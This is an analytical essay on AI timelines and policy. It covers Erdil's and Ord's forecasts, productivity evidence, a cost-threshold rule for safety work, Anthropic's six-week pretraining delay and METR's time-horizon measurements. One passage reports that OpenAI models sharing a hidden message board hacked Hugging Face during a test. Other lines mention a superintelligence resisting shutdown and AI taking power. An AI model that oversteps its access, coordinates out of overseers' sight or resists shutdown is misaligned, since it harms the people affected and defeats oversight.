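To illustrate how much that slowdown matters, suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. At a constant growth rate, this takes seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, it takes 26 years. Erdil's precedent is the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

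So far AI companies have not slowed down in this way. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading company's revenue has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, although the project expects that growth to slow.

Another weakness is the $20 trillion target, which assumes that AI revenue will roughly equal the pay of the people it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the target would fall to $2 trillion, and the slowing curve in the example would reach it in six or seven years instead of 26.

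Erdil answers that AI will not be that cheap. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for humans are hard for machines, because evolution has had a long time to optimise our brains for them. He says computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the remaining jobs, so that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces.

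Erdil estimates that all of Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the same rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years it will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This is a reasonable argument against AI replacing hundreds of millions of office workers soon, but a much weaker one against automated AI research, since no AI company employs anything like four million researchers. To rule that out, Erdil relies on his separate belief that a shortage of chips for experiments and of real-world data would hold back self-improvement.

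### How far Erdil has changed his mind

Erdil discussed his forecasts with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast last week. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises where they disagree. Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier since 2025.

| Forecast | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | About 2045, for all remote work | 2040, for "full automation" |
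| Very fast progress from better software alone | About 10% within ten years | 10–20% within three years |

The two median dates may be for different events. If "full automation" includes physical work, which would be harder to automate, Erdil's median has moved by more than five years. He also worded his software forecasts somewhat differently, but the probability he once spread over a decade now falls within three years.

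Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge. A government that accepted Erdil's number would have to prepare for such an AI within about two years, even though his median is 14 years away.

### Output and productivity

If AI were about to transform the economy, we might expect to see its effects in the statistics by now. In November, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who used to chair the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, looked for them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that building them has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the stock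 market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. In *What If?*, his page about these simulations, Furman warns that the model tends to show small responses, partly because of its limitations.

The 0.3% measures only the effect of spending money on buildings and chips. Furman deliberately left out any productivity gains, so the number would be the same if the data centres had stood idle since they opened, and it isn't evidence of what AI can do. His separate judgement about productivity is more relevant. He thinks AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

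In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found that AI has had small effects on productivity and jobs. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think the speedup mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI little or not at all, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

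Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for (Feng, 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*). After 20 years, the extra point would make output per hour about 22% higher than it would otherwise have been. AI would then be a very successful technology, but its effect would be far smaller than Kokotajlo expects. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that he could find no effect of AI in the productivity figures.

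Other economists read similar figures more hopefully. New technologies often produce a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips, because firms spend time and money reorganising, and later rises. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, describes the transition to AI this way. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the rise began in 2025. However, Carollo and colleagues found that most of the pickup came before generative AI, which counts against his view.

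Furman himself told Feng that some firms are on the downward part of the J-curve. He thinks perhaps 10% have worked out how to use AI and are gaining a lot, while most have barely started. But productivity figures would be weak both on the way down a J-curve and if AI were never going to be very useful, so we can't tell from them which is happening.

### Danger could come before wide adoption

The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 by Lifland and colleagues depends on one company using its own AI for its own research, not on adoption by the rest of the economy. That company already has the engineers and chips, and it does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Narayanan's later stages could therefore be short inside an AI company even if they are long everywhere else.

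His own example of translators shows that AI's abilities can be far ahead of its economic effects. He says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly ten years ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable. Anyone who judged machine translation by the number of employed translators would have badly underestimated it. The table separates arguments about what AI can do from those about how it is used in the economy.

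| Argument | What it is about | Would it delay automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and laws take decades to adapt | Economic effect | Hardly, because one company is enough |
| Agents are unreliable | Capability | Yes, where mistakes are hard to catch |
| AI lacks creativity and judgement | Capability | Yes, if research depends on them |
| Revenue growth will slow | Economic effect, standing in for capability | Only if companies can afford fewer chips |
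| AI needs as much computing power as brains | The cost of using AI widely | Not much, because research needs relatively few workers |
| GDP and productivity have barely moved | Economic effect | No |

Slow adoption could still slow capability if AI has to learn from real work. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the possibility that AGI can't be developed in the lab alone. An AI might need years of experience in ordinary offices to learn things that nobody has written down. If so, the economic arguments about adoption are also evidence about capability. This is plausible for law or medicine, but less so for AI research, where the companies can collect that experience from their own staff.

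Narayanan would reply that a clever AI in a lab has no power until people give it some, and that they can refuse. This is a good reply to the later part of *AI 2027*, in which AI comes to run the economy, because slow adoption would give people more time to notice that something was wrong. Slow adoption offers less protection against a stolen model or an AI-assisted cyberattack, because attackers don't need anyone's approval. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for patient care may take just as long to adopt it for defence against such attacks.

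### The safety work that follows from a longer timeline

Narayanan and Kapoor support a good deal of safety work. Narayanan summarised their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in World Bank conference slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Resilience is society's ability to absorb harm from any source and recover from it. They prefer this to non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few closely watched companies. They think non-proliferation would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on those companies never failing.

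Much of what they recommend would also help if AI arrived early. They want more research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. They also want companies to report harmful incidents, the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and defenders such as software developers to get AI tools. In his keynote, Narayanan said that evaluating AI is a form of alignment because it helps the research community see where it is heading. He suggested devoting perhaps half of a major machine learning conference to evaluation. He also wants politics and policy to prevent AI from owning and running companies, because he thinks that would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned.

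Based on the expert panel's figures, even work that takes 13 years has a roughly 80% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, which leaves time for several attempts at a law.

Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

The two sides do conflict over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them because this promotes competition and helps defenders, and they accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That risk may be acceptable if such an AI is decades away, but if it is a year away, the same policy could give anyone access to the most dangerous models. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

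## The case for acting without settling the date

A government that has to decide on open models this year can't wait to find out whether Kokotajlo or Narayanan is right. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should treat the experts' disagreement as a reason to spread their own probabilities over many years and plan for the whole range, rather than choose between short and long timelines.

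### Why disagreement supports a wide forecast

Anyone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive within three years, or sure that it won't arrive for thirty, has to believe that the many well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Ord finds this unreasonable, because when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. Forecasters also come from different fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, and no one person is in a good position to judge them all.

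Many of these forecasters are very unsure. Epoch AI compiled the leading forecasts in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord thinks averaging the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil drew that year is a reasonable approach.

His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an interval from 3 to 100 years, and gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. He gave the same median and interval in July, four months before METR's report on Anthropic led several other forecasters to expect AI sooner. He also said in July that arrival within nine months was unlikely, but that he couldn't rule it out.

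Ord's argument is weakest in assuming that the people who disagree are equally well informed. METR's evaluators saw internal data at Anthropic that most economists have never seen, and if their evidence is good, their view should count for more. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that all the forecasters share. The argument supports a wide distribution but doesn't show where its middle should be, so 2038 is still Ord's own judgement.

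But a decision may not need much more than this. A sceptic might give Lifland's team a one-in-ten chance of being right, and think AI has no chance of arriving early if they are wrong. The team gives a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, so this sceptic should still put the chance at 3.5–6.5%.

### Why waiting is also a choice

Ord compares a government facing AI to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that experts say has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as usual just because the volcano might not erupt. Ord expects many ministers to make this mistake with AI by hearing that the date is uncertain and then assuming whichever date suits them.

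Other officials may prefer to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks agreement is very unlikely before the events arrive, and by then governments will have time only for "knee-jerk responses". A government that waits for certainty is therefore choosing to rely on those responses. In July he added that the right defences depend on when the volcano erupts. If it erupts within a year, the town has time only for an evacuation plan, but if it takes ten years, the town could also build earthworks to divert the lava. The town should start on both the evacuation plan and the earthworks.

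Volcanologists have more evidence than AI forecasters do, because they can study past eruptions and nobody has seen transformative AI arrive. The analogy also doesn't settle how much the town should spend on earthworks, which might be well worth the money at a 20% chance of eruption and a waste at 1%.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let C be the cost of a piece of safety work, and L the expected loss if AI arrives during the period that the work covers. L already allows for the possibility that AI arrives and does no harm. Let r be the share of that loss that the work would avert, and p the chance of arrival in the period. The expected loss is pL without the work. With the work, the total is p(1 − r)L + C. The work is worth doing if

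p(1 − r)L + C < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL).

In an invented example, the work costs 1 unit, the expected loss is 1,000 units and the work would avert 2% of it. The threshold is 1 / (0.02 × 1,000), or 5%. To use this rule, people only have to judge whether the chance of arrival is above or below 5%; they don't have to know the date.

Most published forecasts for roughly the next five years are above it. On the sceptical side, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, they gave a 14% chance that a "rapid" scenario would best describe 2030. In that scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

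The institute's separate panel of AI experts gave no five-year figure, but its answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Spread evenly over the 13 years, that is about 8% for the first five. The last column below shows the most each forecaster should be willing to pay for the work in the invented example.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% | 7–13 |
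| Ord | Transformative AI within five years | About 20% | 4 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | 4 |
| Economists | "Rapid" scenario in 2030 | 14% | 2.8 |
| Expert panel | AGI within five years | About 8%, if spread evenly | 1.6 |

Everyone in the table should pay if the cost is 1, but only Lifland's team should if it is 5. So the date matters a lot for how much to spend, even when it doesn't affect whether to spend anything. The expert panel's row is the least certain, because the panel may think arrival in the late 2030s is much likelier than arrival before 2032. Its five-year figure could then fall below 5%, and its members could reasonably refuse to pay.

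The result is just as sensitive to r, which is harder to estimate than p because hardly anyone publishes forecasts of how well safety work will succeed. If the work averts 0.2% of the loss instead of 2%, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%.

People also disagree about L. In the working paper behind the economists' survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects annual growth of only about 3.5%. Someone who expects such modest effects from the most advanced AI may also see less to fear from it, whenever they expect it to arrive.

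Some safety work brings a benefit B whether or not advanced AI arrives, which lowers the threshold to (C − B) / (rL). If a log of AI failures saves a hospital more than it costs, the threshold is below zero, and the hospital can decide to keep the log without considering timelines.

### Whether a warning would come in time

The table assumes that the work protects people from the day it starts, but p should cover only the years when the work is finished and still useful. On Ord's March figures, transformative AI has about a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within twelve. A monitoring system that takes three years to build and stays useful for another nine would have about a 40% chance of being in place when transformative AI arrives. If it stayed useful for only two years, the chance would be about 10%.

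A government could avoid paying for work it may never need by waiting for a clear warning before it starts. Waiting is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to finish the work. If a law and an agency take four years to put in place, the warning must come at least four years before the danger.

Let q be the chance that a warning comes early enough. Anyone who waits pays C if AI arrives after a timely warning, loses rL if it arrives without one, and pays nothing if it doesn't arrive. The expected cost of waiting is

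p × [qC + (1 − q)rL].

Waiting is better than acting now if this comes to less than C. (The formula ignores false warnings, which would make waiting more expensive.) With the invented numbers, the answer depends heavily on p:

| Chance of arrival | Chance of timely warning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 8% | 39% |
| 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% |

A member of the expert panel who thinks there is about an even chance of a timely warning should wait, even though 8% is above the 5% threshold. Someone who shares Ord's forecast would have to be fairly confident of a timely warning to justify waiting.

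Recent experience gives little reason for that confidence. Lifland and his colleagues began to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 only last month. If they are right, the world has had about a year's warning. That is enough time to set up incident reporting or sign contracts with outside evaluators, but probably too little to pass a law and staff an agency.

Companies can also miss internal warnings. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

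Even a visible warning may not persuade enough people. Ord compares approaching AGI to walking up a mountain into a cloud. The cloud has a clear edge when seen from the valley, but hikers inside it only notice the mist thickening and can't agree on when they entered. An article in *Nature* argued in February that existing AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, though he accepts that this is debatable. A government that plans to act "when AGI is close" may still be arguing about definitions when AGI arrives.

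Legislatures would then need time to respond, and Amodei describes them as very slow. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He runs one of those companies and wants particular laws, so he has a stake in the argument, but four years is not long for a legislature to write a complicated law and put it into effect.

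### Keeping options open

Waiting can still be the right choice when acting would be hard to undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why, using the example of developing a natural area. A planner who preserves the area can develop it later, but development can't be reversed. That is a reason to hold off if the planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth.

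Suppose a dam would be worth 16, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. The valley's expected value is 15, so a planner who has to decide today should build the dam. But suppose the planner could soon learn what the valley is worth. Half the time it would be worth 30 and the planner would keep it, and half the time it would be worthless and the planner would build the dam. Waiting would yield 23 on average, 7 more than building today, so it is better if the delay costs less than 7.

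People use this argument on both sides of the AI debate. Those worried about bad regulation can point out that a permanent licensing agency would be hard to abolish, and that we will soon know more about which rules work. Those worried about AI can reply that a company can't take back a model people have downloaded, or safely switch off a superintelligence that resists. Mistakes of this kind seem harder to undo than a bad law, which a legislature can repeal, however slowly.

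Preparation is a middle option between acting and waiting. A government can train inspectors and work out how to halt a training run without committing to halt one. But if it has no inspectors, it can't choose inspection later, however strong the evidence becomes. The debate in *The Pacing of the Frontier* follows a letter that called for this kind of preparation. Its signatories wanted AI companies and governments to be able to slow down, but left open whether they should. Preparation is also risky, because a future government could misuse powers that a careful one created.

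Mowshowitz proposes a stricter test, under which a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, r is small for everything that could be ready by then, except measures that gain more time.

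### From incident reports to slowing development

Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which Lifland discusses one by one, range from light measures to demanding ones. The lighter ones would have companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. These measures would take some staff time and cause some embarrassment, but they would help people who use today's systems, so even an official who expects AGI in 2050 could support them.

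Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders costs more, as does giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies have to show outsiders confidential information, and someone has to train the testers. Lifland supports both measures. If the invented example is a rough guide, an economist who gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance could support them too, provided the measures avert at least a percent or two of the loss.

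Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he would still rather trust the government than the companies to make them. Most of the harm from this power would come from mistakes. The forecast matters more here because officials who wrongly block a model deprive people of useful technology.

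The next step is to slow development. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, people would wait 12 years longer for whatever medicines and wealth it might bring.

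A high cost doesn't rule out an action that would work well enough. Suppose that a long slowdown costs 100 in the same invented units and averts 30% of the loss. The threshold is 100 / 300, or 33%, and only the estimate from Lifland's team is above it. If the slowdown averts 60%, the threshold is 17%, and Ord's and Erdil's estimates are above it too. Erdil actually thinks it is too early for a pause, while Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society has a compelling reason to lift it.

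### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has already taken one of the more expensive steps by delaying its next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was due to start in November, but Amodei announced that the company had put it off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision, so Anthropic was acting without waiting for a warning.

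Delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects that include alignment.

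The six-week delay, though, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and presumably many of the resulting improvements will go into the January run.

A waiting period would buy more time, because it would apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also tested this idea, using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

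| Measure | Lifland: Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland: TED-AI | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

These estimates roughly agree, but they come from the same family of models, so they are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but neither the delay nor the proposed waiting period would add nearly that much time.

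The two-to-three-day figure doesn't measure the benefit of the work Anthropic does during the delay. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing the next model, the delay could be well worthwhile even if it doesn't slow AI down at all. The security work also had to come before the training run to protect that run from the start. Anthropic's critics are right that the delay hardly slows AI down, but the stronger case for it is that six weeks of extra preparation might make the next model safer, though nobody outside the company can yet tell how much safer.

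### Objections

If L is large enough, a rule that multiplies probabilities by losses would justify almost any expense to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, so anyone could win an argument by imagining a worse disaster. The chances of arrival in the table are far higher than one in a billion. But L also includes the chance that AI causes a catastrophe once it arrives, which some forecasters think is tiny.

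Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of human extinction from AI have no good evidence behind them, because there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory to calculate from. They point out that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A high estimate among the experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among the superforecasters.

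Track records can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was less accurate than one who always gave the true probability.

This is a serious problem for the threshold rule. In the invented example, cutting L by a factor of 100 raises the threshold from 5% to 500%, so no forecast could justify the work. The range of views about catastrophe is therefore a bigger obstacle to agreement than the range of views about dates. People who want to act despite a wide range of possible dates must also argue that advanced AI would be dangerous.

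The same uncertainty makes it hard to justify doing nothing. Someone who refuses to spend 1 unit is betting that prL is less than 1, with no better evidence than the other side has for its figure. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a government needs a justification to limit people's freedom but not to leave them alone. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on open models than against a public grant for security research or Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run.

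False alarms are a more practical worry. Ord points out that when people hear a predicted year, they feel entitled to complain once it arrives and nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027*. If the year passes quietly, the public may ignore the next warning, which could be correct.

The rule can include this cost. If a false alarm would do damage K, the threshold becomes

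(C + K) / (rL + K).

With K at 4, the invented threshold rises from 5% to 21%, just above Ord's one-in-five chance. But the damage comes mostly from naming a date. A company can tighten its security without predicting that the world will change in 2027, and an official can truthfully say that AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The AI Futures Project took a bigger risk by putting 2027 in the headline of its November forecast, although it gave TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving later.

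Some early rules would do harm even if the forecast behind them were right. Restrictions on open models could leave defenders with worse tools than attackers. A long pause could let companies stockpile chips and race ahead when it ended, a danger Ord accepts in the moratorium he favours. If a rule increases the expected loss, r is negative and no probability of arrival can justify the rule. Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about how. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

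The risk of making mistakes in early rules is a good reason to begin with measures governments can learn from, such as incident reports and independent tests, and to give riskier rules an expiry date. It is a weaker reason to wait for the ideal rule, because a legislature that has never regulated AI will probably also make mistakes with its first law in 2035, when the systems may be much more dangerous.

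The cost C should also include the good that the money and people would have done elsewhere. If a government's best alternative would produce three units of benefit for each unit spent, the invented threshold rises from 5% to 15%, just above the economists' 14%. In their survey, 72% of the economists supported retraining workers whose jobs AI might take, and they thought it would raise growth slightly. Retraining would do some good even if dangerous AI never arrived, so expensive safety work has to do more good than retraining would. The comparison is different for an AI company, because the engineers it moves to alignment would otherwise be making its models more powerful.

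## Do gains on measured tasks predict general ability?

The threshold rule requires people to choose a chance of arrival, and those who choose a high one often cite a single chart, METR's chart of how long a software task AI can complete. The line has climbed steeply since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Narayanan agrees that models are improving very quickly, but he and Kokotajlo disagree about what this means for work that a computer can't mark as right or wrong.

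### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and times the attempts. It takes the geometric mean of the successful ones as the task's "human time". For the remaining tasks it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
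2. It runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times per task, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation for METR's original curve:

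ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 6 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. On tasks twice as long, the model succeeds 35% of the time. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 3.4 hours or less, so the horizon depends heavily on how much reliability the user needs.

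The hours in a 17-hour horizon are the time people would need for a task, and AI usually finishes much faster. An AI with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every 17-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

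Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, while a standard version of METR's curve implied about 60%. On these tasks, a system that succeeds once will usually succeed again, which partly answers Narayanan's worry about agents that fail at random.

### How fast the horizon has grown

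METR has published three versions of the measurement. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

| Version | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
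| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | Recent models, with new tasks | 3.6 months |

The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best models now reach up to 27 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months means about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. But in January METR had already found a faster rate for models since 2024, so the November figure doesn't show that growth has sped up again this year.

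METR had to add longer tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy to measure the best models. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, using estimates for the other 26.

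### From 27 hours to a year of work

If the horizon doubles every D months, it will grow from 27 hours to a target of T hours in

D × log₂(T / 27) months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. Counting from METR's update on 20 November, the formula gives these dates:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
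| Work-year | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

In 2025, METR's researchers extended their original trend and projected that in 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work. Even if growth in task length fell back to that pace tomorrow, AI would reach this point about two years earlier.

These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as in the example above, the dates for 80% success will be 2.3 doublings later, or about eight months at the fast pace and 16 months at the slow one.

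The pace could change in either direction. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could very quickly increase the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, while it was a small share of their total. Once that share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the total. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 2.9 months it found in January for models since 2024, but METR used different sets of tasks for the two figures, so the difference may not mean that growth has slowed. Kokotajlo expects growth to accelerate.

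It is also unclear what a work-month horizon would mean. METR counts only tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't add up to a 1,000-hour task. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, pointed out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would do a three-year project alone or with regular feedback from a manager, because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a human.

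### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when only a few people tried it or nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

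An error that affects all tasks by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's testers all take twice as long as a typical engineer, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, so the line on the chart is too high but has the right slope.

If the November estimate of 27 hours were off by a factor of up to 2.3, the true horizon would be between 12 and 62 hours. That is an error of only 1.2 doublings each way, or about four months at the current pace, so the work-month date would fall between spring 2027 and January 2028. Anyone planning around these dates has much more reason to worry about the doubling time than about the 27-hour estimate.

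An error in human completion times that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and AI progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this. The estimated times for long tasks could also be too long or too short, and Kwa says this could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

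The choice of tasks probably matters more than the timing. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than ErnestScribbler found in any version.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty by looking at which AI systems had solved it. They found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. On all 12 measures they tried, their curves also predicted AI's results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fitting.

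This mostly affects systems from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the points almost matched METR's horizons. The trend therefore seems to reflect steady improvement on these tasks, even if "hours" is a somewhat misleading unit.

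Their criticism matters more for the future. The tasks they analysed take up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer ones must follow the same line. If day-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could push the horizon past 167 hours. If the longer tasks are much harder, AI could keep improving while the horizon barely moves. The dates in the extrapolation table are based on the assumption that neither happens.

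*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady trend is almost built into the method. METR assumes a particular shape of curve and developers are trying to improve at this kind of task, so a new model that solves one more task will nearly always land on the trend. This is a fair warning about small differences between models, especially where METR has few tasks. But it can't explain the whole trend. METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so the trend would have flattened if models released over two years hadn't solved harder tasks than earlier ones.

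Gregory Lewis, another critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that capability has no natural scale, an objection that applies to every benchmark. A higher score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. For some abilities, nearly all the value comes from the first successes. An AI that made a major scientific discovery in 1% of its attempts would change the world, and raising that to 50% might matter less than getting to 1% did.

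Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and its successors have horizons of ten hours a year later and 100 hours the year after. Progress has accelerated if we count in hours, because a gain of nine hours was followed by a gain of 90, but it has been steady if we count in doublings, because the horizon grew tenfold each year. Lewis argues that neither count is the real speed at which AI is becoming more capable.

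Employers pay for human hours, so hours have a practical meaning that most test scores lack. This makes them a sensible unit for asking how much programming AI could take over. But we can't use the chart to predict when an Automated Coder might arrive, let alone an AI that could take power from humans, without also guessing the time horizon each would need.

### Work that a program can't mark

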